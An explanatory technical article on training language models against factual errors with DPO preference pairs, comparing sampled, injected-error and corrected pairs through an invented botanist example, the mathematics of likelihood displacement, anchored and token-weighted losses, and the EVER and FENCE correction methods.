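# Training language models on corrected versions of their own factual errors

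## Three ways to build a preference pair for factual accuracy

Large language models mix true statements with false ones that usually read just as fluently. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and preference training is one way to reduce them. Developers take two responses to the same prompt, called a preference pair, and mark the better one as chosen and the worse one as rejected. They then adjust the model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The training procedure doesn't check whether either response is true, so anything the model learns about accuracy has to come from how the pairs were built.

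Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of Marta Lindqvist, an invented botanist, and the model writes: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala. She published her flora of Gotland in 1912." Everything here is true except the date, which should be 1907.

To build a sampled-and-verified pair, a developer asks the model for another biography and has a fact-checker, usually a program, rank the two. The new biography gives the right year for the flora but puts Lindqvist's later teaching job in Visby instead of Kalmar. It still ranks higher because a larger share of its claims is true.

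To build an injected-error pair, the developer takes an accurate biography and has someone, in practice another language model, add an error to a copy, such as changing the birthplace to Lund. The accurate text is the chosen response and the altered copy is the rejected one. This method doesn't use the model's own mistake about 1912.

A corrected pair keeps the faulty biography as the rejected response. The chosen response is the same text with 1912 changed to 1907.

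| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-and-verified | "Born in Uppsala, the Swedish botanist Marta Lindqvist spent nine summers on Gotland. Her flora of the island came out in 1907, and she later taught at a school in Visby." | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala. She published her flora of Gotland in 1912." |
| Injected-error | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala. She published her flora of Gotland in 1907." | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Lund. She published her flora of Gotland in 1907." |
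| Corrected | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala. She published her flora of Gotland in 1907." | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala. She published her flora of Gotland in 1912." |

An injected-error pair and a corrected pair look the same, since each consists of two texts that differ in one word. The model itself made the error in the corrected pair, while the error in the injected-error pair was inserted deliberately.

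### The DPO loss

Most work on such pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older recipe trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss. For one pair it is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

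and training minimizes the average of $\ell$ over all pairs in the dataset.

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the words and word pieces the model produces one at a time). The reference model gives the same response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

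The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Dividing by its probabilities makes the loss depend only on how much training has changed the probability of each response. At the start both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the chosen response then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls to about 0.63. It falls to the same value if the chosen response drops to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. This is called likelihood displacement.

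The constant $\beta$ comes from the objective behind the loss, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. This divergence measures how far the trained model's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily. Each update pushes up the log-probability of $y_w$ and pushes down that of $y_l$, with more force on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The loss uses the total log-probability of each whole response, so no term singles out the word that was false.

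### Scoring a text claim by claim

To rank two samples a developer needs a number for how accurate a text is. The usual one is FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues in *FActScore* (2023). The procedure splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

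$$f(y)=\frac{S(y)}{N(y)}$$

where $N(y)$ counts the atomic facts in response $y$ and $S(y)$ counts those among them that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit: in ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human annotators gave ChatGPT a FActScore of 58.3%, at a cost of about four dollars per biography, and an automated version estimated such scores with an error rate below 2%.

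The faulty Lindqvist biography makes five claims (Swedish, botanist, born in Uppsala, wrote a flora of Gotland, published it in 1912). Four are true, so it scores 80%. The other sample makes eight claims, of which seven are true, so it scores 87.5%. Each contains one error, but the longer sample wins because it makes more true claims.

This follows from the definition. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that support is never debatable, that every fact weighs the same, and that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Because facts are weighted equally, a wrong year counts as much as a wrong profession. The score also measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

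### Pairs from the model's own samples

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned this score into training data with a method called FactTune, the starting point for sampled-and-verified pairs. They sampled ten biographies per person, scored each one, and paired every two with different scores, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. In the conference version, Tian and colleagues (2024) report that training Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on these pairs cut errors per biography from 6.49 to 2.76 and raised correct facts from 13.47 to 19.32.

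The checker can work without an encyclopedia. Tian and colleagues also scored claims by how consistently a language model answered the same question over twenty tries, and *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) prompts the model to evaluate its own responses. The consistency score was weaker on biographies. Errors fell to 3.51, but correct facts also fell, to 11.74, so part of the gain in percentage accuracy came from shorter answers.

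Sampled pairs are realistic because a model wrote both responses, including the mistakes. But mistakes appear in both responses, and Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask-DPO* that DPO then rewards the false sentences in the chosen response and penalizes the true ones in the rejected response. Training on the Lindqvist pair, for example, would make the false claim about the school in Visby more probable. And if every sample had given 1912, no pair could have trained the model against it. Yang, Luo and colleagues raise this objection for models that describe images. They argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) that errors common to both responses survive, so the method needs a lot of data and repeated rounds.

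Two samples also differ in length, order, tone and choice of detail, and the loss cannot discount these differences. One result suggests that they may matter. When GPT-4 compared the writing of models before and after FactTune with FActScore rankings, it rated the trained model more fluent in only 33 of 100 cases. Tian and colleagues did not test whether stylistic differences inside the pairs caused this, but nothing in how the pairs are built prevents it. In an extreme case from *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), whose rejected responses are samples from the model in training, the rejected response was factually correct and differed from the chosen one only in style. The paper's remedy was to swap the labels.

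### Pairs with planted errors

Injected errors avoid most of this, because the developer knows where the error is and can leave everything around it unchanged. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues use synthetic errors in F-DPO, a method described in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026). They prompt a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, and mix the results with ordinary preference data to make 45,000 pairs. They swap the labels wherever the chosen response is false and the rejected one true, and increase the loss on pairs where only the rejected response is false. The hallucination rate of the open model Qwen3-8B fell from 0.424 to 0.084, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which had also labelled the training data. No ablation removes the synthetic errors, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the gain.

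(A prompt that asks for a full rewrite, as F-DPO's does, also gives up some of the precision. The rewriting model is free to change phrasing along with facts.)

Planted errors may not be the ones the model makes on its own. A model that never places Lindqvist's birth in Lund gains little from learning to avoid that error, and the training does not address its mistaken belief in 1912. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image-description models, whose dominant hallucinations stayed dominant after training on responses unlike their own. Realistic errors are also hard to generate. According to *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT could plant simple errors such as a wrong name but struggled to make subtler kinds plausible. *Mycelium* (2026) warns that hallucination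 detectors that perform well on synthetic errors do not necessarily perform well on natural ones, though this bears on training only by analogy.

Synthetic errors can be realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an injector for multiplication mistakes and compares its output with 100 genuine errors from each of three models. The synthetic samples included between 95.3% and 99.0% of the real errors. Similar coverage is probably out of reach for biographies, which can go wrong in many more ways than multiplication. Even with such high coverage in multiplication, the training did not produce self-correction. Self-correction is a different goal from avoiding errors in the first place, but the result suggests that realistic mistakes are not sufficient by themselves.

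### Corrected pairs and the two meanings of "on-policy"

A corrected pair is meant to have both advantages. The rejected response contains an error that the model really made, and the chosen response differs from it only where the text was false. The drawback is that the new words come from a human annotator, a stronger model, or a program that consults a document, rather than from the model itself. Some of them may state a fact that the model did not learn well in pretraining. The editor may also smooth a sentence or add a detail, which introduces some of the stylistic differences that the pair was meant to exclude.

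Whether borrowed words are a problem depends on how far the chosen response is "on-policy", and researchers use that term in two senses. (A "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the model viewed as a source of responses.)

On-policy text, in the strict sense, is text sampled from the model being trained. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for methods that draw new responses from the current model as training proceeds, and classes ordinary DPO as offline because DPO trains on a fixed dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term slightly more loosely, to include samples from a recent checkpoint.

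In the looser sense, on-policy text is any text to which the model gives high probability, whoever wrote it. Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)>\epsilon$, where $m$ is the image to be described and $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses the same definition. A passage of 150 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-45}$ even if the model wrote it, so the threshold must depend on the text's length.

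In FactTune, Tian and colleagues used biographies sampled from Llama-1 to train both Llama-1 and Llama-2. For Llama-2, the resulting pairs are off-policy in the strict sense. But the pipeline first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled responses and used the result as the reference model. That model presumably gave the responses reasonable probability, which would make the pairs on-policy, or close to it, in the loose sense.

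In the strict sense, a corrected response is off-policy because the model did not write it. In the loose sense, the answer depends on how likely the model was to write it, which can be measured. The corrected Lindqvist biography changes only one word of the model's text, replacing 1912 with 1907. The model could easily have written this version if it gave 1912 a probability of 50% and 1907 a probability of 40%, but not if it gave 1907 a probability of one in a million.

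The reason to care lies in the mathematics of DPO. The ideal solution to the objective behind the loss is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The trained model is a reweighted version of the reference model. A response that starts with almost no probability needs an enormous reward to end up with a noticeable amount. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn a chosen response whose reference probability is near zero. "Never" is too strong for real models, which give every token at least some probability, but the difficulty grows as that probability shrinks.

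The case for corrected pairs depends on two questions. The first is whether the corrected response, including the words the model didn't write, is close enough to the model's own distribution for the model to learn it. The second is whether a pair that differs only in the false words gives a better training signal than a ranking of two whole samples, which may also differ in style and in other errors. The answers may differ, since an editor might change only the false words and still produce a response the model cannot learn, or rewrite loosely and produce one the model learns easily, along with a new style.

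## What preference training learns from two nearly identical responses

Most of the text in a corrected pair appears in both responses. Suppose the faulty biography of Marta Lindqvist is extended to read: "She published her flora of Gotland in 1912, two years before the First World War, and later taught in Kalmar." The editor changes only the date, from 1912 to 1907. Both responses then share a prefix $p$ (everything before the date) and a suffix $s$ (everything after it). They differ only in the edited span, which is $a_l$ (1912) in the rejected response and $a_w$ (1907) in the chosen one.

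### Which words the loss depends on

A language model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it. The log-probability of a response is therefore a sum of three parts, leaving out the prompt, which is the same throughout:

$$\log\pi(y)=\log\pi(p)+\log\pi(a\mid p)+\log\pi(s\mid p,a)$$

DPO uses only the difference between $\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\log\rho(y_l)$, where $\rho$ is again the factor by which training has changed a probability. Call this difference the margin $M$. The prefix contributes the same amount to both responses, so it cancels exactly, which leaves

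$$M=\underbrace{\log\rho(a_w\mid p)-\log\rho(a_l\mid p)}_{\text{edited span}}+\underbrace{\log\rho(s\mid p,a_w)-\log\rho(s\mid p,a_l)}_{\text{suffix}}$$

The cancellation is a real advantage over pairs of sampled responses. If the fact-checker missed a mistake earlier in the biography, that mistake sits in the prefix of both texts, and the loss neither rewards nor penalizes it. (Its probability may still drift, because the same parameters produce every word.)

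The edited span provides the training signal the developer intended, which is to raise the probability of 1907 relative to 1912 at that point in the sentence.

The suffix is identical in both responses, but it does not cancel out of the margin because the model's probability for it depends on the text before it. For example, "two years before the First World War" follows 1907 in one response and 1912 in the other. Training can widen the margin by making those words more likely after 1907 or less likely after 1912, and neither change teaches the model when the flora was published. In a long biography with one early correction, the suffix may contain hundreds of tokens and the edited span only one or two.

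### A lower loss with a rarer true date

Leave the suffix out for now and suppose that the reference model, at the point where the date comes, gives 1912 a probability of 0.40 and 1907 a probability of 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, compare two possible results of training:

| | 1912 (false) | 1907 (true) | Anything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.693 |
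| Outcome A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.555 |
| Outcome B | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.9875 | 0.498 |

In outcome A, the true date is five times as likely as before training and the false one a quarter as likely, so the margin is $\log 5+\log 4=\log 20$, about 3.00. In outcome B, the true date is half as likely as before training and the false one 1/160 as likely, so the margin is $\log 80$, about 4.38. B has the lower DPO loss, even though the model writes the true date half as often as before training.

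The loss depends on probability ratios, so halving the false date's probability always adds $\log 2$ to the margin, whether the drop is 20 percentage points (from 0.40 to 0.20) or an eighth of one point (from 0.0025 to 0.00125). *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the outsized influence of the rejected response to this property of the logarithm. Similarly, for a rare fact, raising the true date's probability from one in a million to five in a million adds as much to the margin as raising it from 0.02 to 0.10.

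Training can go further than outcome B. The loss approaches zero as the probability of 1912 does, provided the probability of 1907 doesn't vanish at the same rate. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for a model with one free parameter per response and a dataset in which no response appears twice. Under those assumptions, the solutions with the lowest loss include models that give every chosen response a probability near zero. Increasing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out. Real models share parameters between responses, but Fisch and colleagues consider the assumption of separate parameters less artificial than it looks, because real models have so many parameters and are typically trained on each comparison only a few times.

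Outcome B is a small case of likelihood displacement, a term that Razin, Malladi and colleagues introduced in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. In the Lindqvist example, the lost probability could go to "the early 1900s", which would be harmless, or to 1910, which would be a new error. Few alternatives to a correct date are harmless, since only one year is right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where few responses are correct and DPO often lowers performance.

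### How the true date can lose probability

Training may not reach B, even though B has the lower loss. Whether it does depends on how the model's parameters link the probabilities of different words.

A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If each score could move independently, a DPO step on the edited span would raise the score of 1907, lower the score of 1912 by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. For a small step of size $\delta$, the log-probability of 1907 would change by $\delta\,(1-0.02+0.40)=1.38\,\delta$. Under this assumption it always rises, so training would move in the direction of A. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves that one-token responses behave this way if training changes only the model's last layer and the model spreads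 its probability evenly over a set of candidates that includes both tokens.

Training usually changes the earlier layers too, and then the scores are no longer independent. Each token's score is the inner product of that token's vector with a hidden state, the vector that summarizes the text so far. Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional vectors: (1, 0) for 1907, (1, −1) for 1912 and (0, 1) for 1910, which has the remaining probability of 0.58. If training can change only the hidden state, a DPO step moves it along (0, 1), the true date's vector minus the false date's. The score of 1907 does not change, that of 1912 falls, and that of 1910 rises. Since the probabilities must sum to one, 1907 becomes less likely. When its probability has halved to 0.01, that of 1912 has fallen to about 0.06 and that of 1910 has risen to about 0.93.

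Razin and colleagues analyse the general case, in which both the hidden states and the token vectors can change. The chosen token is more likely to lose probability when its vector resembles the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point along the difference between the two. They tested this with agree-or-disagree questions that required one-word answers, training on a single prompt at a time. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, but spelling variants of "Yes" took its place. The results were worse when the chosen and rejected words were similar. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and some of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

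A true date and a false date are presumably at least as similar to a model as "No" and "Never", so training on corrected pairs could also make the preferred response less probable. But the preferred word in these experiments usually started with a probability close to 1, so its probability could drop a lot but hardly increase. The true date in a corrected pair typically starts with a much lower probability, which leaves more room for an increase.

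When training pushes down the probability of one output without a matching push up for another in the same context, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the lowered output was already rare. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write. Corrected pairs are comparatively safe because the rejected text is a sample from the model and both dates compete in the same context. Training can also raise the probability of responses similar to the chosen one. In a test described in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single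 pair made the chosen response and others with a similar meaning more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. This would be harmless if the similar responses were equally accurate.

The most extreme destination comes from Fisch and colleagues, who study a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and gives each word one score that applies at every position. Suppose that all scores start equal and the model trains on the Lindqvist pair alone. Everything the two texts share cancels, so training raises the score of 1907 by some amount $\tau$ and lowers that of 1912 by the same amount. With $n$ words in the text and $V$ words in the vocabulary, the log-probability of the chosen response is

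$$\log\pi(y_w)=\tau-n\log\bigl(V-2+e^{\tau}+e^{-\tau}\bigr)$$

The probability of the corrected text rises at first, then starts to fall once 1907 makes up more than about one in $n$ of the words the model produces, which is its share in the corrected text. From then on, probability shifts towards a "biography" that only repeats "1907". (Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the corrected text's probability shrinks with every step, which is compatible with the early rise.) Their result requires responses of equal length and a model that cannot learn where in a sentence a date belongs. Transformers can learn this, so we should not expect them to produce a page of repeated dates. But the example does show how a pair that differs in one word can train a model to favour that word without training it to write the sentence around it.

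### The words after the edit

Yuan and colleagues also worked out how preference training affects two responses that differ by one token in the middle. To first order, it leaves the probability of the shared prefix unchanged, raises the probability of the chosen token at the edit, and lowers the probability of every shared token after it. The chosen response's total probability therefore drops more when the shared suffix is longer.

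Suppose the model gives the next word in the shared suffix a probability of 0.9 after the true date and 0.8 after the false one. DPO pushes the word up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Each push is proportional to one minus the word's probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. Because the two contexts differ by a single word, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and the net push is 0.1 downward.

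Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, which they trained to label the sentiment of tweets. With the one-word responses "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen one lost probability, and when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it lost more. The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some identical words were almost parallel. The theory only partly explains these results, because the chosen response lost probability in the suffix cases even though they did not meet the condition Yuan and colleagues had derived for such a drop. They suspect that their first-order approximation was too loose.

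A more serious difficulty is that the theorem relies on an assumption that tends to fail for corrected pairs. The assumption, taken from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which first drew attention to displacement in pairs with few differences, is that each shared word is at least as probable after the correct text as after the incorrect text. This is plausible in an injected-error pair, since the suffix originally continued an accurate sentence. In a corrected pair, however, the model wrote the suffix after its own mistake. Text sampled after the incorrect date, 1912, is on average at least as probable after 1912 as after 1907 (the average difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which is never negative). Where the assumption fails, the argument reverses and the shared words become more probable.

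This effect is welcome only when the suffix is true, and here it is false. "Two years before the First World War" was correct for 1912, but the flora came out in 1907, seven years before the war. The editor changed the date but not the phrase that depended on it, so the chosen response now contradicts itself. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.60 after 1912 and 0.05 after 1907. The upward push after 1907 is then 0.95 and the downward push after 1912 is 0.40, so training makes the leftover error more probable. The margin formula gives the same result without any assumption about shared parameters, because its suffix term increases when "two years before the First World War" becomes more likely after 1907.

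Dependent errors can appear well beyond the next clause. A biography that gives the wrong profession in its first sentence may go on to describe prizes, colleagues and a university post that fit only that profession. An editor who corrects claims one at a time can miss these errors, and a fact-check of the original text does not cover contradictions that the edit created. Checking the corrected text again from the start would find many of them, but it would require more edits and move the chosen response further from what the model wrote.

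Edits can also make the surrounding text read unnaturally. If the model wrote "an Austrian botanist" and the editor changes only the nationality, the chosen response contains "an Swedish botanist". The reference model assigns "Swedish" a very low probability after "an", regardless of what it has learned about Lindqvist, and DPO then trains the model to produce a grammatical mistake. Similarly, deleting the false sentence "She moved to Visby in 1915" leaves "There" in the next sentence, "There she taught at a girls' school", with no place to refer to. A deletion also trains the model to go straight to the following sentence, without giving it a true statement to replace the false one.

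### Does a small edit distance cause displacement in practice?

Pal and colleagues saw the chosen response lose probability during DPO on pairs with small edit distances, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions are needed to turn one response into the other. According to the summary in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024), Pal and colleagues analysed generation token by token and found that DPO could widen the gap between such responses while making both less likely.

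Razin and colleagues tested edit distance on UltraFeedback, a large collection of general chat preferences. They ranked the pairs by normalized edit distance, took groups of 512 pairs at five points along the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. The ranking didn't predict displacement. The chosen responses gained probability in nearly all groups, and the few declines were small.

A measure of their own did predict it. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the model's hidden states over each response, giving one vector $H_w$ for the chosen response and another $H_l$ for the rejected one, and computes

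$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2=\langle H_w,\,H_l-H_w\rangle$$

For every model, groups with higher scores lost more probability, without exception. Despite the word "similarity", a corrected pair that differs by a single word scores close to zero, because the two sums are nearly equal. Ordinary pairs can score far higher, especially if the rejected response is the longer one. By this measure, a one-word correction isn't an extreme case. However, the score sets all the coefficients in the underlying theorem to 1, a simplification that is riskier when the large terms cancel.

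Some evidence even favours small distances. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained three small chat models on many versions of a preference dataset and found that a smaller average edit distance went with larger gains on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness (the correlation was −0.51). They attribute this to reduced noise, since responses with fewer irrelevant differences give a clearer signal. However, even the tightest dataset for which they list the distance averaged 339 token edits per pair, far more than corrected pairs have. Cutting 500 differences to 340 probably removes a lot of noise, but a benefit in that range is weak evidence about pairs with only one difference.

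Neither experiment establishes whether one-word corrections cause displacement. GPT-2's sentiment labels are the closest in form, but their suffixes were stock phrases. Displacement is best treated as a risk that developers can check for by tracking the probability of the chosen response, and preferably of the edited words alone, during training.

### Anchors and token weights

Several remedies add an anchor, a loss term that controls whether the probability of a response rises or falls in absolute terms. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which applies a penalty whenever the chosen response drops below its reference probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, apart from notation, the loss is

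$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta M-\lambda\max(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w))\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Outcome A incurs none. In outcome B the true date has halved, so the penalty is $\lambda\log 2$, and any $\lambda$ above 0.2 is enough to make A the better outcome. With $\lambda=1$ the loss for B rises from 0.498 to 0.829.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that DPO-Positive has the same underlying problem as DPO. The example partly supports this. The penalty for halving the true date's probability is fixed, while the reward for lowering the false date's probability has no limit. With $\lambda=1$, the outcome with the halved probability therefore beats outcome A again once the probability of 1912 falls below about one in 100,000.

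A bigger weakness for corrected pairs is that the penalty depends on the probability of the whole response. If the probability of 1907 halves in a 150-token response while each of the other 149 tokens becomes half a percent more probable, the probability of the whole response rises and the penalty is zero. Replacing $\rho(y_w)$ with $\rho(a_w\mid p)$ would fix this by restricting the penalty to the edited span.

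Another common anchor simply adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response:

$$\ell_{\text{NLL}}=-\log\sigma(\beta M)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here a $\lambda$ of about 0.025 is enough to put A ahead of B. The added term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on every word of the corrected text. The shared prefix no longer cancels, so an early error that the fact-checker missed becomes more probable, as do dependent errors and awkward joins. DPO-Positive has this effect only while the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model.

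Both anchors work as intended on ordinary data. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, DPO-Positive and three losses with a likelihood term raised the probability of the chosen summaries, whereas plain DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected summaries. The theory predicts that pushing harder on the chosen response makes it harder to lower the probability of a similar rejected response. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs that were mostly two refusals, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate more.

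Some losses instead change the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fisch and colleagues add $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, which grows when the trained model stops producing responses that the reference model would produce. In their summarization experiments, this did not improve on methods that train the model to match a separate reward model's scores. Anchored preference optimization (APO) lets the developer decide whether training should raise or lower the probability of the chosen response. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalizes the response that the reference model would give if it always picked the most likely token, because displaced probability is likely to move there. This penalty seems too indiscriminate for factual text, since much of that response may be true.

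In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a deeper explanation by showing that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that measures drift only on the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, every response in the dataset ends up at no more than $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. For a corrected biography, any equally accurate paraphrase would meet this condition. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by $\rho(y)$ separately for each response, which strengthens the restraint on a response whose probability has dropped. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of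 the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the untrained model's in 34.7% of cases, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO. The chosen summaries still lost some probability under SquaredPO, and DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch.

Anchors leave the suffix in the loss. Heavier weights on the edited tokens reduce its share:

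$$\ell_{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\gamma M_{\text{span}}+M_{\text{suffix}}]\bigr),\qquad\gamma>1$$

Here $M_{\text{span}}$ and $M_{\text{suffix}}$ are the two parts of the margin. RLHF-V, a method for image descriptions, uses weights of this kind. Yuan and colleagues propose going further with a mask that keeps only the tokens that matter in the loss. Their method has to learn the mask during training, but with a corrected pair, a word-by-word comparison of the two texts provides it without any learning. Cutting both responses off right after the edit has much the same effect. Either way, "two years before the First World War" no longer affects the loss.

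Weights improve error localization but do not address displacement within the edited span. With $\gamma=5$ and no suffix, the loss is 0.202 for outcome A and 0.106 for outcome B, so outcome B has the lower loss even though its model writes the true date less often. A developer who wants the model to write the true date more often also needs an anchor on the edited words.

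## Corrected biographies: EVER and FENCE

Two projects have trained models on corrected biographies and then measured the accuracy of new biographies. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) corrects each sentence of a biography before the model writes the next. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure with a trained fact-checker called FENCE. It also compares corrected biographies with ranked samples, using the same checker for both, which makes its experiment the most direct test of corrections on long text.

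### How EVER corrects a text

EVER starts from a sentence the model has just written. It uses prompts to pick out the concepts that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places, and to turn each one into a yes-or-no question. In one example, the model described Shin Jea-hwan as an artistic gymnast who was born on November 2, 1998 and grew up in a family of travelling circus performers. The sport, the date and the circus family each get their own question. The model then labels each concept true, false or "not enough information", using either its own memory (self-query) or web search results (evidence retrieval).

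If a concept is false, the model repairs it. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, the model rewrites the whole sentence. EVER then checks the new sentence and adds a "not sure" flag to anything it still can't verify. The model writes the next sentence only after this check, continuing from the repaired text.

This order prevents many dependent errors, because EVER fixes a mistake before the model can build on it. But the result is not a minimal edit. After the first repair, the model is continuing a different text, so the corrected biography may have little in common with the one it would otherwise have written.

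The rewriting also affects sentences with no proven error. Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 concepts that EVER had labelled "not enough information". In 65% of cases the evidence did not mention the point, and in another 15% it was relevant but required a further inference. Another 9% were matters of opinion, such as whether a footballer had left a lasting impact on the game, and the remaining 11% were mistakes by the checker.

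### Training on EVER's output

Running EVER takes two to three minutes per biography with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on its output can give a model some of the accuracy without the wait. Kang and colleagues used EVER biographies as chosen responses and ran DPO on Llama-2-7B-chat. They describe the rejected response as the uncorrected text, but in the experiment they used 20 other biographies of the same person, sampled from the model without correction. The two responses in each pair therefore differ in much more than the repaired facts.

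The untrained model had a FActScore of 36.8% on biographies of 183 people. Training on self-query corrections raised it to 47.3%, compared with 45.4% for FactTune, which ranks the model's own samples. Training on corrections based on web search raised it further. The table also shows each method's accuracy when Llama-2-7B-chat runs it directly on the test people.

| Source of the chosen biographies | FActScore when run directly | FActScore after training |
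|---|---|---|
| EVER, checking from memory | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| EVER, checking by web search | 76.9 | 52.8 |
| EVER, web search for both writing and checking | 86.4 | 53.9 |
| Web search for writing, no correction | 79.4 | 50.2 |

The trained model matches the full procedure in a single pass when the procedure uses self-query, but falls far short when it uses web search. Between the first two rows, the full procedure's accuracy rises by 30 points and the trained model's by 5.5. A model can apparently learn to use what it already knows more carefully, but it learns much less of what the search engine supplied.

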